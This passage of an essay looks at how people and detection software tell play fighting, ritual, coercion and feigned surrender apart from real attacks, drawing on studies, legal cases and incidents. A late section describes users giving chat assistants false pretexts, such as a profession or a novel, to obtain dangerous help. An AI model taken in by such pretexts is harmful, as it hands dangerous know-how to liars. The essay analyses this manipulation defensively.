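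Bekoff concluded that the bow works like punctuation and signals to the partner "I still want to play". Coyote pups fight more than the others, and their bows were the most concentrated around the dangerous bite. One dominant female tried 40 times to get her brother to chase her and succeeded once, the only time she had bowed first. A single success is only suggestive. The study was also small, with ten adult dogs and four pups of each kind, and it measured when bows occurred, not what happens without them.

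Later research suggests a different function for the bow. Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts (2016) found that adult dogs mostly bow after a brief pause, which suggests that the bow restarts a game. *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies* reports the same for dog puppies, whose partners became more active after a bow, but wolf puppies' bows did not clearly have this effect. Both accounts could be right, since a rough bite may cause the pause. On either account, the bow comes a moment before or after the bite, so someone who sees only the bite misses it.

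### How children's play fights differ from real ones

Children have no play bow, but researchers broadly agree on what separates their play fighting from real fighting. The criteria in the table come from a review by Smith and StGeorge (2022), *Play fighting (rough-and-tumble play) in children*. The last column adds what an observer would need to see.

| Feature | Play fighting | Real fighting | What an observer needs |
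|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and voices | Smiles and laughter | Anger or distress | A close view, or sound |
| Restraint | Soft blows | Full force | A view of how blows land |
| Turn-taking | Children swap roles | One child stays on top | Most of the bout |
| Beginning | An invitation | No agreement | The moments before |
| End | The children stay together | They separate | The moments after |

Only the first two features can be detected in a single moment, and a distant camera without a microphone may record neither. A five-second clip from the middle of a bout doesn't include the invitation or the parting, so a system that receives only that clip lacks some of the best evidence.

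### How often people judge correctly

Boulton (1993), in *A Comparison of Adults' and Children's Abilities*, showed 44 adults a tape of playful and aggressive fights among middle school pupils. Boulton scored their judgments against the majority view of children aged 8 and 11 who had already judged the same tape. All 20 men and 22 of the 24 women agreed with the children's view significantly more often than chance. The adults made fewer errors than the 8-year-olds and about as many as the 11-year-olds. Men were more likely to mistake aggression for play, and women to mistake play for aggression.

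Teachers find it harder to tell play fighting from real fighting on the playground than on film. Schäfer and Smith (1996), in *Teachers' perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school*, showed 20 filmed fights to 30 teachers and 20 children aged five to seven, who tended to agree about them. But the teachers said that at work they had difficulty telling the two apart on about a third of occasions. Sometimes children gave them false information, and sometimes the teachers had missed part of a complicated sequence, as software does when given only a five-second clip.

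Children who took part in a fight know things about it that onlookers do not. Smith, Smees and Pellegrini (2004), in *Play fighting and real fighting*, showed children aged five to eight films of bouts, including some they had taken part in. Participants used more and better criteria than onlookers to tell play from real fighting, such as the rules of the game they had been playing. They still had part of this advantage a week later. Asking the children can therefore be more useful than watching the film again, although the teachers' experience shows that children do not always tell the truth.

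Very young children may not be able to explain the difference between play and real fighting. According to earlier research cited in *Play fighting at the playground* (2025), 90 to 94 percent of primary school children think they can tell them apart, compared with 69 percent of preschoolers. Of the 56 Portuguese preschoolers interviewed for the new study, 12 could not name any difference, and only one mentioned facial expression as part of play fighting.

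Evidence is mixed on whether professional camera operators can predict trouble. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) tested 50 professionals and 50 untrained people on real street footage. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, and 18 others looked as similar as possible but led to nothing. Viewers could tell the two groups of scenes apart, helped by gestures and body position, but the professionals did no better than the untrained people. In a smaller study described in *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010), 12 experienced operators were right about only 55.5 percent of 24 clips, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The viewers had to predict trouble, which is harder than classifying a fight in progress, but the results still give little reason to assume that a trained operator will correct a machine's mistakes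 about play.

### What datasets count as violence

Software learns to distinguish play from attack using examples, so its results depend heavily on how people label them. Hockey Fight, a widely used dataset, contains 500 clips of fights and 500 of ordinary play from the National Hockey League. The ordinary play counts as harmless, even though it is rough. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (2022) reports that recent methods reach about 98 percent accuracy on these clips, and describes them as not very challenging. A program could do well by learning what a brawl on ice looks like, which would not help it tell whether two boys on a lawn are playing or fighting.

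Violence-detection datasets usually label staged fights as violent. *Violence Detection in Videos* (2021) mentions a dataset of fights from action movies, on which a detector reached 90 percent. In *Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Messina and colleagues, 2022), volunteers pretended to rob and fight one another on a moving bus. *RWF-2000* (2019) searched YouTube for phrases such as "real fights", kept whatever was subjectively judged violent, and cut it into five-second clips.

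Using actors is sensible, since nobody should start real fights to collect data. But a program trained on acted fights labeled as attacks will treat a convincing performance as an attack. When a drama class rehearses a stabbing in view of a school camera, the program will raise an alarm, as it was trained to do.

In *Deep learning for automatic violence detection*, Sernani et al. (2021) noticed that an earlier detector flagged hugs, claps, high fives and small hits as violent, so they built a dataset that includes such behavior as nonviolent examples. The dataset comes close to testing whether a detector can recognize play, but a friendly slap is much easier to classify than two friends wrestling on the ground.

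The categories a model is given can rule out a correct answer. The instructions to the models in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) defined fighting as a close-quarters physical fight, with wrestling as an example, and "normal" as routine, nonviolent activity, so brothers wrestling for fun fit both definitions.

### What recent models do

Models that combine video and language can now detect violence without special training. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) reports strong results for several of them on standard sets of violent and nonviolent clips. Naming the kind of incident is harder. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), the best model without special training chose the right category 65 percent of the time on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage.

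The best results so far come from Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*. They asked whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, mostly from films, online videos and news. A single model that received both picture and sound scored 0.968 on a scale where 1 means catching every violent clip without a false alarm. Two people judged a sample of the clips using written rules: sport played within its rules did not need attention, film scenes counted as real, and ambiguous play fighting was to be marked "unsure". None of the clips that either person marked "unsure" was a play fight, so the near-perfect score is little evidence that the model can tell play from attack.

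The study does show the value of context. One of its systems, which searched a list of observations for particular items such as weapons, raised 13 false alarms that a simpler system avoided by reading all the observations in order. Eight of them came from objects that a detector had misidentified. The search returned these detections without the surrounding descriptions that made them implausible. The searching system also missed a real hockey fight in which a player struck someone with a stick, though it had read a description of the fight.

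The two people also relied on sound or speech in 86 and 94 percent of the clips they thought needed attention. When a person had relied on sound, a standard audio program detected a violent noise in 76 percent of shootings, but only 25 percent of fights and 11 percent of incidents of abuse. Such programs detect gunshots more easily than blows and cries, which matter more for telling a play fight from a beating.

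*A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people could tell who did what to whom in clips averaging under six seconds. The best of 17 model configurations answered 47 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for people. Models labeled 37 percent of victims and 32 percent of bystanders as aggressors, apparently because those people were close to the action or easy to see. Timing information helped one model, which improved from 41 to 51 percent when it received 16 frames instead of one.

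The researchers also asked four models to describe whether the behavior in a clip was socially appropriate. Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 90 percent of the aggressive clips but wrongly found aggressive or inappropriate behavior in 59 percent of the harmless ones. The most balanced of the four, InternVL2.5-8B, was right about 61 percent of aggressive clips and 66 percent of harmless ones. If a playground camera recorded 1,000 play fights and 10 turned serious, a system with Qwen's error rates would raise about 585 false alarms and 9 correct ones. The false alarm rate for play could well be higher, since a play fight looks more like an attack than most harmless clips do.

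Most of these were small models that anyone can download. None was among the strongest systems of late 2026, which may do much better. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Mokhtari and colleagues report a separate error rate for play fighting, the number a buyer would most need before putting such a system in a schoolyard.

### Robot combat and chess

Some past mistakes occurred even though the necessary information was available. In August 2019 YouTube took down videos of robot combat, a hobby in which people build machines that smash one another with hammers and saws. The notices cited the company's animal cruelty rule, which forbids making animals fight, but the videos contained no animals. YouTube restored them and admitted the error, which automated software probably caused.

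In June 2020 YouTube briefly blocked the channel of Antonio Radić, a popular chess commentator, without explaining why. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh and Rupak Sarkar, then at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that software had misclassified talk of black attacking white. In a 2021 study they ran two hate-speech classifiers on more than 680,000 comments from chess channels, then read 1,000 of the flagged comments. About 82 percent were not hate speech. Because they read only flagged comments, this figure doesn't show how often the classifiers flagged chess comments overall.

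In both cases, the harmless explanation was clear from the context, since the fighters were visibly made of metal and the comments were posted under videos about chess. Better models can fix errors of this kind because the information they need is already available.

### Three customs

Ritual is often harder to tell from attack than play is, because the explanation may be a custom that nobody present states. A haka is a Māori performance in which people stamp, slap their chests, widen their eyes and shout. They perform it at funerals, weddings and graduations as well as before rugby matches. At some traditional welcomes, a warrior advances on the visitors with a long wooden weapon and lays a token on the ground to find out whether they are a threat. A visitor who picks it up shows that the group comes in peace. An observer who didn't know the custom could mistake the warrior's advance for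 an attack.

Rugby allows the haka but keeps the teams apart. The opposing team may face it but must not advance past the halfway line, and organizers fined France for doing so at the 2011 World Cup and England in 2019. Distance also mattered in New Zealand's Parliament in November 2024, when three members of Te Pāti Māori, a Māori political party, left their seats to perform a haka at members of a rival party whose bill they opposed. Parliament later suspended all three after a committee found that their conduct could have intimidated other members. Everyone there knew what a haka was, but they disagreed about whether this one had gone too far. An observer could judge that only by considering both the custom and what happened in the chamber.

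A kirpan is a blade that initiated Sikhs carry as a religious duty. An airport scanner that detects one is working correctly. Custom explains why the passenger has the blade, but the scanner can't confirm the explanation, and another passenger might grab it. Accommodation rules therefore mostly limit what anyone could do with the blade. In *Multani* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada overturned a school's total ban on a boy's kirpan and allowed him to wear it under his clothes, in a wooden sheath sewn inside a cloth cover. The judges noted that nobody had reported a violent incident involving a kirpan in a Canadian school in a hundred years.

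Airport rules for kirpans vary by country. Canada allows blades of up to 6 centimeters in the cabin on most flights, but kirpans on flights to the United States must go in checked baggage. India lets Sikh passengers on domestic flights carry a blade of about 15 centimeters. A screening system can apply the rule for its own gate without assessing a passenger's sincerity, so the kirpan is the easiest of the three customs to handle automatically.

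The third custom involves real wounds. On Ashura, the day when Shia Muslims mourn the killing of the Prophet's grandson Husayn in 680, a minority of mourners cut their scalps or beat their backs with bladed chains. Many Shia clerics condemn the practice. A moderator who recognizes the banners, the chanting and the date will not mistake the procession for a massacre or a suicide attempt. Ashura falls about 11 days earlier each year in the Western calendar, so a fixed date in a list of holidays would be wrong by the next year.

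Knowing all this does not settle whether the video should stay up, because graphic-content rules also protect viewers. YouTube bans gory footage posted to shock, makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, and age-restricts some videos. A news report on Ashura easily fits these exceptions, but a mourner's phone video with no commentary may not, even though he doesn't mean to shock anyone. A customary act can also be harmful. In 2008 an English court convicted a man of child cruelty for encouraging two boys to beat themselves with a bladed chain at an Ashura ceremony.

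### When a ritual is a threat

The Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group, has burned crosses since 1915, both at its own ceremonies and to terrify Black families. Virginia made it a crime to burn a cross in order to intimidate someone, and the law treated the burning itself as enough evidence, on its face, of that intent. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two incidents from 1998. Barry Black led a Klan rally in a field, with the owner's permission, where a cross at least 25 feet tall burned within sight of a public road. In Virginia Beach, Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara tried to burn a cross in the yard of James Jubilee, a Black neighbor who had asked about gunfire behind Elliott's house.

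The Court held that a state may punish cross burning meant to intimidate, as a kind of true threat. But it threw out Black's conviction, and four justices explained that the law could not treat the burning itself as proof of intent. A burning cross might be a threat to a particular person, a display of loyalty among Klan members, or a scene in a film. A jury has to consider who burned it, where, and in front of whom to tell which it was. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed because he thought nobody burns a cross to make a political point, given the Klan's history of terror.

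A filter that flagged every burning cross would repeat the mistake in Virginia's law, but ignoring anything ceremonial would be worse, because the filter would then ignore what the men did in Jubilee's yard. A wide enough picture would have shown that the cross stood on a neighbor's lawn, but not the quarrel over the gunfire or what the Klan had done to people who received such warnings.

### When play turns into a fight

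A correct judgment that people are playing can later become wrong. Bateson gave the example of the Andaman Islands, where two groups made peace by letting each side strike the other in a ceremony. Someone could always mistake a ceremonial blow for a real one, and the peacemaking would then become a battle.

Children's play fights rarely turn serious. Tes' *When is a fight not a fight?* reports that only 1 percent did in a study of 44 Sheffield boys aged six to eight, and *Play fighting at the playground* cites a figure of about 0.3 percent. Tes' *Boys will be boys* reports that the Sheffield fights turned serious when someone got hurt by accident or when a troublemaker provoked the other child.

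Tes contrasts the 1 percent of play fights that turn serious with teachers' belief that about 30 percent of serious fights grow out of play, and suggests that teachers exaggerate. But both figures can be true, because they are percentages of different things. If 1,000 play fights produce 10 serious ones, and another 23 serious fights start in other ways, then about 30 percent of serious fights began as play. The teachers in Schäfer and Smith's study made a more doubtful claim, that nearly a third of *play* fights turn real, which would lead a supervisor who believed it to break up many harmless games.

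Smith and StGeorge note that play is much more likely to turn into fighting when it involves children whom their classmates reject. Play and fighting are also harder to tell apart in adolescence, because teenagers show less restraint and swap roles less often, and one of them may use the excuse of play to show that he is stronger. Software tuned on seven-year-olds would probably miss some of this among fifteen-year-olds.

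A system that has classified a bout as play should therefore keep watching for changes, such as when the laughter stops, one child stays on top, or one tries to leave and the other holds on. A single hard blow is weaker evidence, because children often get the game going again themselves. The Portuguese preschoolers described apologizing, telling a joke, or getting up and carrying on. Waiting a few seconds to see whether they do so carries little risk on a playground, but it would be dangerous if one of them had a knife.

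Longer clips, sound and better models should help distinguish play and ritual from attack when the evidence is in the scene. They will not reveal that today is the dress rehearsal or that the visitors are about to receive a traditional welcome. Someone has to supply that context through a school calendar, a list of permitted events or a call to a person who knows. If nobody can, the system should report what it detected, such as two people grappling or a man advancing with a staff, and leave it to someone who can find out to decide whether it was an attack.

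## When behaviour and intention differ: coerced attackers and feigned surrender

Two brothers wrestling on a lawn mean no harm and do none, so a system that recognizes their intention can stand down. Recognizing intention isn't enough when captors have tied a bomb to a girl, because the bomb can kill everyone near her even though she may only want to be rid of it. It also helps little when a soldier pretends to surrender to draw the enemy closer, because he is trying to make them misread his intention.

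The main views differ on what a system should respond to in such cases. The law of war relies mostly on conduct, such as raising hands or firing a shot. People who guard schools pay most attention to the capacity to do harm, because a gun can kill regardless of what its owner intends. Those who want to judge words in context care most about the speaker's intention.

### Children forced to carry bombs

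The UN verified that Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in northeastern Nigeria, used 90 children in suicide attacks between 2013 and 2016, according to UNHCR's *Nigeria*. UNICEF's *Use of children as ‘human bombs’ rising in north east Nigeria* (2017) counted 83 children between January and late August 2017 (55 girls, most of them under 15, 27 boys, and a baby strapped to a girl). By December, the total for the year had reached at least 135 in Nigeria and Cameroon, almost five times the figure for 2016, according to UNICEF's *Children under attack at shocking scale in conflicts around the world*. The practice seems to have declined since. The office of the UN's special representative for children and armed conflict, OSRSG CAAC (2026), reports nine child bomb carriers in Nigeria in 2019.

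UNICEF calls children sent on bombing missions "above all, victims, not perpetrators". The New York Times (2017) interviewed 18 girls whom Boko Haram had sent on such missions, and all of them had resisted by begging civilians or the authorities for help. Their accounts are good evidence that many of the children are unwilling, but because reporters can interview only survivors, they can't show how often a child carrying a bomb manages to give herself up.

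Surrendering is also dangerous for coerced attackers. One teenager said that when she was 16, her captors drugged her, put a suicide belt on her and sent her with two other women, one carrying an infant on her back, to blow up soldiers at a checkpoint. The three decided to turn themselves in, which meant approaching armed men while wearing bombs, just as attackers would. *They ordered her to be a suicide bomber. She had another idea* (2020), which tells her story, cites UNICEF as saying that nervous soldiers sometimes kill women who try to surrender. Members of a vigilante force also said that they shot a woman who approached their outpost, and that her bomb exploded. She may have been coming to attack them or to ask for help.

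The suspicion extends to children who carry no bombs. UNICEF found that many children who had escaped from Boko Haram faced rejection at home because people feared they were bombers.

### The dispute over innocent threats

Philosophers call someone who endangers others through no fault of their own an *innocent threat*. Robert Nozick gave the standard example in 1974. You are trapped at the bottom of a well, and somebody throws a man down it. Landing on you would save him but kill you, and your only defence is to destroy him with a ray gun as he falls. Nozick asks whether you may do so.

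Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill a man who is falling onto you if he would otherwise kill you. You have a right that he not kill you, and he is about to violate it, even though he is not to blame. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that a falling man does not violate anyone's rights any more than a falling stone does. The man has no more control over what is happening than a bystander has, and most people agree that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself. Thomson and Otsuka disagree about whether a person can violate a right without doing anything.

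Jeff McMahan argues that a person becomes liable to defensive force by being responsible for an unjust threat. The falling man isn't responsible at all, while people who act under coercion vary in how responsible they are. An adult who drives a car bomb because captors are holding his family has made a terrible choice and bears some responsibility for it. A drugged child with a belt tied to her bears practically none, so on McMahan's view she has done nothing to lose her protection from defensive force.

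Jonathan Quong defends the same permission as Thomson, but on different grounds. He argues that each of us may give our own life extra weight, so you may kill the falling man even though he has kept all his rights. This argument works best for the person in the well. It is harder to apply to a passerby with a ray gun, and harder still to a sentry robot, which has no life to favor. The robot's designers would have to justify its shot by the lives of the people it protects, and the girl's life would count too.

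Neither side would defend killing her when a gentler method would work, so the disagreement matters mainly when she is walking into a crowd and nobody can stop her any other way. People who simply count lives would then shoot. For those who see her as a bystander, shooting would mean killing one innocent person to save many, which some moral theories forbid. Engineers cannot settle this by improving the detector, because both sides already agree that the bomb is real.

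### What coercion changes

The cost rule used earlier assumed that a correct decision to respond costs nothing. This is false for a coerced attacker, because shooting her kills an innocent person even if the alarm was right. Let K stand for that loss. The response is then the cheaper choice when:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss) − K)

The earlier example used invented losses of 9,000 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, which put the threshold for shooting at 90 percent. If K is 500, the threshold rises to about 95 percent. If K is as large as the loss from a miss, it reaches 100 percent, and shooting is never the better choice. But K is small compared with the harm a bomb could do in a crowded market, so force can still be the better choice under the formula, even against someone who is completely innocent.

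The choice of means matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose a girl wearing a bomb stops 50 meters from soldiers who are behind sandbags. If they shoot her, she dies. If they tell her to stand still, clear the road and call a bomb disposal team, there might be a 20 percent chance that the bomb goes off first and kills only her. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 if they wait and one if they shoot. Even after she pleads for help, the soldiers have to keep their distance, because the people who sent her may be able to set off the bomb remotely.

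Coercion changes how much blame a person deserves and which means others may use against them, but it does not by itself remove the danger. A system should therefore base different decisions on different facts. A person's capabilities determine how far away to stay, and their actions matter most in deciding whether anyone may use force. Their intentions matter for predicting what they will do next and for deciding afterward whether to punish them.

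### People forced to defraud others

The same rule applies to crimes without weapons. In Southeast Asia, criminal groups recruit people with false job offers, lock them in guarded compounds and force them to run online scams. A Thai victim told the UN human rights office that managers demanded $9,500 a day in proceeds and threatened people who fell short with fines, beatings or sale to another compound.

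Estimates of the number of victims conflict, partly because they count different things. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), puts the scam-centre workforce at 300,000 or more, but that includes managers and members of criminal networks. At a July 2026 briefing, the UN's migration agency, the IOM, put the number of people trafficked in the tens of thousands, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026), a UN News story about the same briefing, refers to hundreds of thousands a year. Different definitions of trafficking may explain part of the gap. OHCHR counts people as trafficked if they were deceived or coerced into the work, and treats their consent as legally irrelevant. Nobody has properly screened many of the workers who have left the compounds,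 so "tens of thousands" is the safer claim.

Under the *non-punishment principle*, states should not punish trafficking victims for crimes they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. The principle appears in Article 14 of the Southeast Asian countries' 2015 convention on trafficking, and guidelines from 2025 apply it to serious crimes such as online scams. In June 2026, UN member states agreed for the first time that people whom traffickers compel to commit offenses are victims and that states must treat them as such, according to *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by ICAT, the UN's coordination group on trafficking.

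In practice, police still arrest some victims after their release. Aid groups in Thailand told OHCHR that they had helped 34 such victims, some of whom spent years in detention. A court cleared eight of them in July 2025. Another victim said that during his rescue, a police translator told him to write that nobody had abused him in the compound. A later screener who relied on that statement would have wrongly concluded that he had been there willingly.

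The principle also leaves hard cases, because "direct consequence" is open to interpretation. A Bangladeshi victim said he was ordered to beat other workers. If refusing meant a beating for him too, he has a stronger claim to protection than a worker who later accepts a promotion and recruits his own friends. National laws on duress also set limits. In England, duress can excuse most crimes but not murder.

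A bank's fraud filter should block a transfer from a pensioner's account even if the person who tricked her is a prisoner, since she loses the money either way. The UN put losses from scams across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. But closing someone's account for good is a judgment about blame, and the filter provides little evidence for that judgment. OHCHR's experts observed that victims whose accounts the syndicates had used could be permanently excluded from banking.

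Blocking a payment may also hurt the captive who arranged it, because managers torture workers who miss their targets. That harm is terrible, but letting the money through would reward the traffickers and harm someone else. It is better to block the payment and pass on what it reveals about the compound. ICAT asks banks and technology platforms to preserve evidence and help identify victims, while protecting privacy and the victims' safety.

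### Silent calls for help

A *duress signal* lets a coerced person tell others what is happening without alerting the captor. Some burglar alarms have a second code that appears to switch the system off but silently notifies a monitoring company. A pilot can report a hijacking by entering 7500 into the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar. In 2020, the Canadian Women's Foundation introduced a hand signal for people who are not free to speak. The person shows an open palm, tucks in the thumb and folds the fingers over it. In Kentucky in 2021, a missing 16-year-old girl made the signal from a car, and another driver recognized it and called the police.

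Under American procedure, a controller who sees the transponder code asks the pilot to verify it, so a pilot who set it by mistake can say so. If the pilot confirms it or doesn't answer, the controller asks nothing further about it, keeps following the flight and alerts the authorities. A camera system that recognized the hand signal would need similar discretion, because a message on a screen in the shop could get the person hurt.

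To use one of these signals, a person has to know it in advance and be able to send it. Many of Boko Haram's captives could not do both, and people in scam compounds often lose their phones. Captors will also recognize any signal famous enough for strangers to recognize, while a secret signal works only with people who already know it.

False alerts are also likely to outnumber real ones. If people enter the duress code by accident once in every 10,000 times they switch off an alarm, and under real duress once in a million, only about 1 percent of the alerts will be real. In November 2019 a pilot at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport accidentally triggered a hijacking alert, and the security forces responded in strength. Frequent mistakes of this kind are acceptable if the response is a quiet check, but not if it is an armed raid.

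Even a genuine duress signal means only that someone is acting unwillingly. Hijackers may still fly the plane into a building after the pilot sends the code, and an attacker could fake a signal to make guards hesitate. Recipients should change how they approach, but keep treating the plane, car or explosive belt as dangerous until someone has made it safe.

### Feigned surrender

A person who feigns surrender looks harmless but is still dangerous. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which it defines as "inviting the confidence of an adversary" in a protection under the law of war, with the intent to betray that confidence. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are lawful because they mislead the enemy without exploiting his respect for the law.

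Article 37 prohibits feigning death or surrender only when the deception is used to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A soldier who plays dead so that the enemy will walk past has not broken it, but one who plays dead to shoot them in the back has. Read literally, the article does not cover soldiers who raise their hands to lure an unmanned drone closer and then destroy it, because they have not killed, injured or captured anyone. Their deception would still make the next surrender to a drone less believable. An older rule against misusing the white flag might apply if they had waved one.

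The US Department of Defense's report to Congress on the 1991 Gulf War describes two cases from the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji. Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons, but when a Saudi patrol went forward to accept their surrender, other Iraqis fired on it from buildings on both sides of the street. In the same battle, an Iraqi officer approached with his hands in the air, then drew a pistol from his boot and fired, and he died in the fighting that followed.

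Only one side's account of these incidents is available. The first could have been a misunderstanding like the one at Goose Green, where some soldiers wanted to surrender and others did not. The actions of the officer with the hidden pistol are harder to explain innocently. The report also covers a third incident, in which Iraqi tanks entered Khafji with their turrets turned backward. Some journalists suspected perfidy, but the department replied that a reversed turret is not by itself a recognized sign of surrender.

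### What raised hands are worth

Suppose that 20 percent of the enemy soldiers a unit meets intend to surrender. Of these, 90 percent raise their hands, and so do 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 soldiers, 200 intend to surrender and 180 of them raise their hands. Of the other 800, 40 do the same. That makes 220 pairs of raised hands, of which 180 are genuine:

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

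Feigned surrender makes it harder for others to surrender later because, as Sparrow notes, troops who have been betrayed once are unlikely to trust the next surrender. The table uses invented figures to show how quickly trust could collapse.

| Situation | Intend to surrender | Others who raise their hands | Raised hands that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trick spreads | 20% | 5% | 82% |
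| More soldiers try the trick | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Fearing that the enemy will shoot, fewer try to surrender | 10% | 15% | 40% |

In the second row, soldiers who sincerely surrender behave exactly as before, but the enemy has less reason to believe them. If the enemy responds by shooting at people who raise their hands, surrendering becomes more dangerous and fewer people try it, which makes the remaining signals look even less trustworthy. The last row assumes that people who feign surrender continue regardless, although some would stop once the trick no longer worked. Betrayal mainly harms people who had no part in it, which is a good reason to punish it severely.

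In the first row, 18 percent of raised hands are not genuine. Some of those soldiers may have raised their hands in panic, or may hope to run away later, so the chance of an ambush is lower than 18 percent. It is still far too high for anyone to approach with a lowered rifle. By the earlier thresholds, it justifies a warning but is well below the 90 percent needed for a shot.

A unit that fired on everyone with raised hands would kill nine people who were sincerely surrendering for every two who were not. Article 41 does not require this calculation, because a mere suspicion of a trick does not justify an attack. Evidence of a trick, such as a wire under a jacket, has to concern the person in front of the soldiers. Even when a unit has already faked one surrender and surrenders again, Sparrow argues that an attacker would have to be very confident, before attacking, that the first surrender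 was a deliberate trick and that the second is another.

Cover and distance reduce the remaining risk. Soldiers behind a wall can order the man to stop 40 meters away, turn around and kneel. Suppose 95 percent of people who are really surrendering obey, compared with 30 percent of the others. If he obeys, the odds that he is genuine rise from 4.5 to 1 to about 14 to 1, a probability of about 93 percent.

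The best orders are ones that an attacker cannot follow without giving up the attack. A man can raise his hands with a pistol still in his boot, but if he takes off his shirt, he can't be hiding a bomb under it. Such orders test his intention because obeying them leaves him less able to attack. They will not reveal every weapon, and failure to obey is still not proof of hostility. The person may not understand the order, so a sentry gun that can speak only one language should not treat silence as refusal.

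### The three hostages in Gaza

On December 15, 2023, three Israeli hostages who had probably escaped their captors walked toward Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a neighborhood of Gaza City. Without being asked, Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz had taken off their shirts, as a cautious soldier would have ordered them to do, and one of them held a white cloth. Herzi Halevi, the head of the Israeli army, said the next day that they had gone shirtless so nobody would suspect them of carrying anything on their bodies, according to The Algemeiner's *IDF Chief of Staff on the Death of Three Hostages in Gaza* (2023).

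A soldier identified three men as threats and shot two of them dead. The IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) reports that the third man, Haim, fled into a building, and that commanders ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard him shout in Hebrew "help" and "they are shooting at me". The commander repeated the order to hold fire and called to him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

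The army had received several clues over the previous five days, but fear of a ruse had led troops to discount them.

- **December 10, a note.** Soldiers found the word "help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas member's identity card. They took it for bait.
- **December 10, voices.** During a battle, soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from inside a building. They suspected a trick to draw them in, "as had happened in the past", and thought the building might contain explosives. They left it and called in helicopter and tank fire.
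- **December 14, signs.** Drone footage showed "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 meters from where the men later died. Blue barrels stood nearby, like those the troops had found in other booby-trapped places, so the army suspected a trap.

Three days after the killings, soldiers recovered a camera from an army dog that had died in the battle on December 10. The camera had recorded the hostages' voices.

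Each suspicion was understandable. Fabian (2023), in *‘We failed in our mission,’ IDF chief acknowledges*, quotes an army spokesman who said that gunmen, unarmed and in civilian clothes, had tried to lure troops toward bombs. But the possibility of a ruse should only weaken a cry for help as evidence of hostages. It doesn't prove that there are none. If deceivers and hostages are equally likely to call out in Hebrew, the cry doesn't change the odds that hostages are present. The clues also deserved more weight together than separately, though perhaps less than unrelated clues would, since one deceiver could have planted them all.

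The inquiry suggests that the larger mistake was underestimating the chance of meeting hostages in the first place. Commanders knew there were hostages in the area, but the soldiers were not sufficiently aware that they might meet some outside a planned rescue. If soldiers think such a meeting is almost impossible, even a shirtless man with a white cloth may not change their minds. Better communication could have helped more than a clearer view. The first soldier's view was limited, but he still reported after the shooting that one of the men had been holding a white flag.

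Halevi concluded that the deaths could have been prevented. The three men had not moved threateningly, and when there is no immediate threat or clear enemy, he said, "there is a need for a moment of examination before firing". The inquiry also found that the soldiers had acted without malice and, as they understood the situation, correctly. But the day after the shooting, Halevi had said that it broke the army's open-fire rules. These statements are easier to reconcile if the inquiry's finding is about blame and Halevi's earlier statement is about conduct, since fear and exhaustion may excuse a soldier even when the shooting broke the rules.

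A machine would not have been exhausted, but it might have fired too if it had been instructed to treat white flags in Shejaiya as probable bait. It could also have had an advantage in Haim's case, because a hold-fire order sent as data can reach every connected weapon despite the noise of a tank, unless the enemy has jammed the link.

### False stories told to a chat assistant

A user can give a chat assistant a false but innocent-sounding reason for a dangerous request, such as his profession or a novel he is writing. Like raised hands in a surrender, the claim is useful because most people who make it are honest. It is much easier to fake than a surrender, since the user risks nothing by typing it and can open a new conversation if it fails.

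The claim should count for more the more often honest users make it compared with liars. Once liars learn which stories work, they will tell them at least as often as honest users do, and the claim will be weak evidence. Details that fit the rest of the conversation are better evidence, though a patient liar can invent those too. The assistant cannot make a physical check, such as asking a man who surrenders to remove his shirt to show that he is unarmed. An organization that has verified its users can sometimes vouch for them, but most people who ask innocent questions have no one to vouch for them.

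The assistant's equivalent of cover and distance is to give help that is valuable if the user's story is true but of little extra use to a liar. A novelist, for example, usually needs to know how a scene would feel and what its consequences would be, and seldom needs working instructions. When the possible harm is small, the assistant can believe the user, as a shopkeeper doesn't ask why someone is buying a kitchen knife. When the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small share of liars may be too many, and the few honest users who really need the help will have to go elsewhere.

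A user's lie also shifts some of the blame from the assistant's developer to the user, much as coercion shifts it from the captive to the captor, but neither shift protects the person who gets hurt. Like people who feign surrender, users who lie also harm honest people. Every successful deception gives a company a reason to ignore the same explanation from everyone else, as OpenAI now does with requests to reconstruct past attacks.

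## How to test whether a system recognizes withdrawal

A test has to catch both systems that accept every sign of withdrawal and systems that accept none. The basic tool is the contrast pair, two test cases that share the same threat cue, one dangerous and the other harmless because of context. For example, two clips might show the same man pointing the same pistol at the same shop clerk, with a film crew standing beside them in only one.

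### Why accuracy hides the failure

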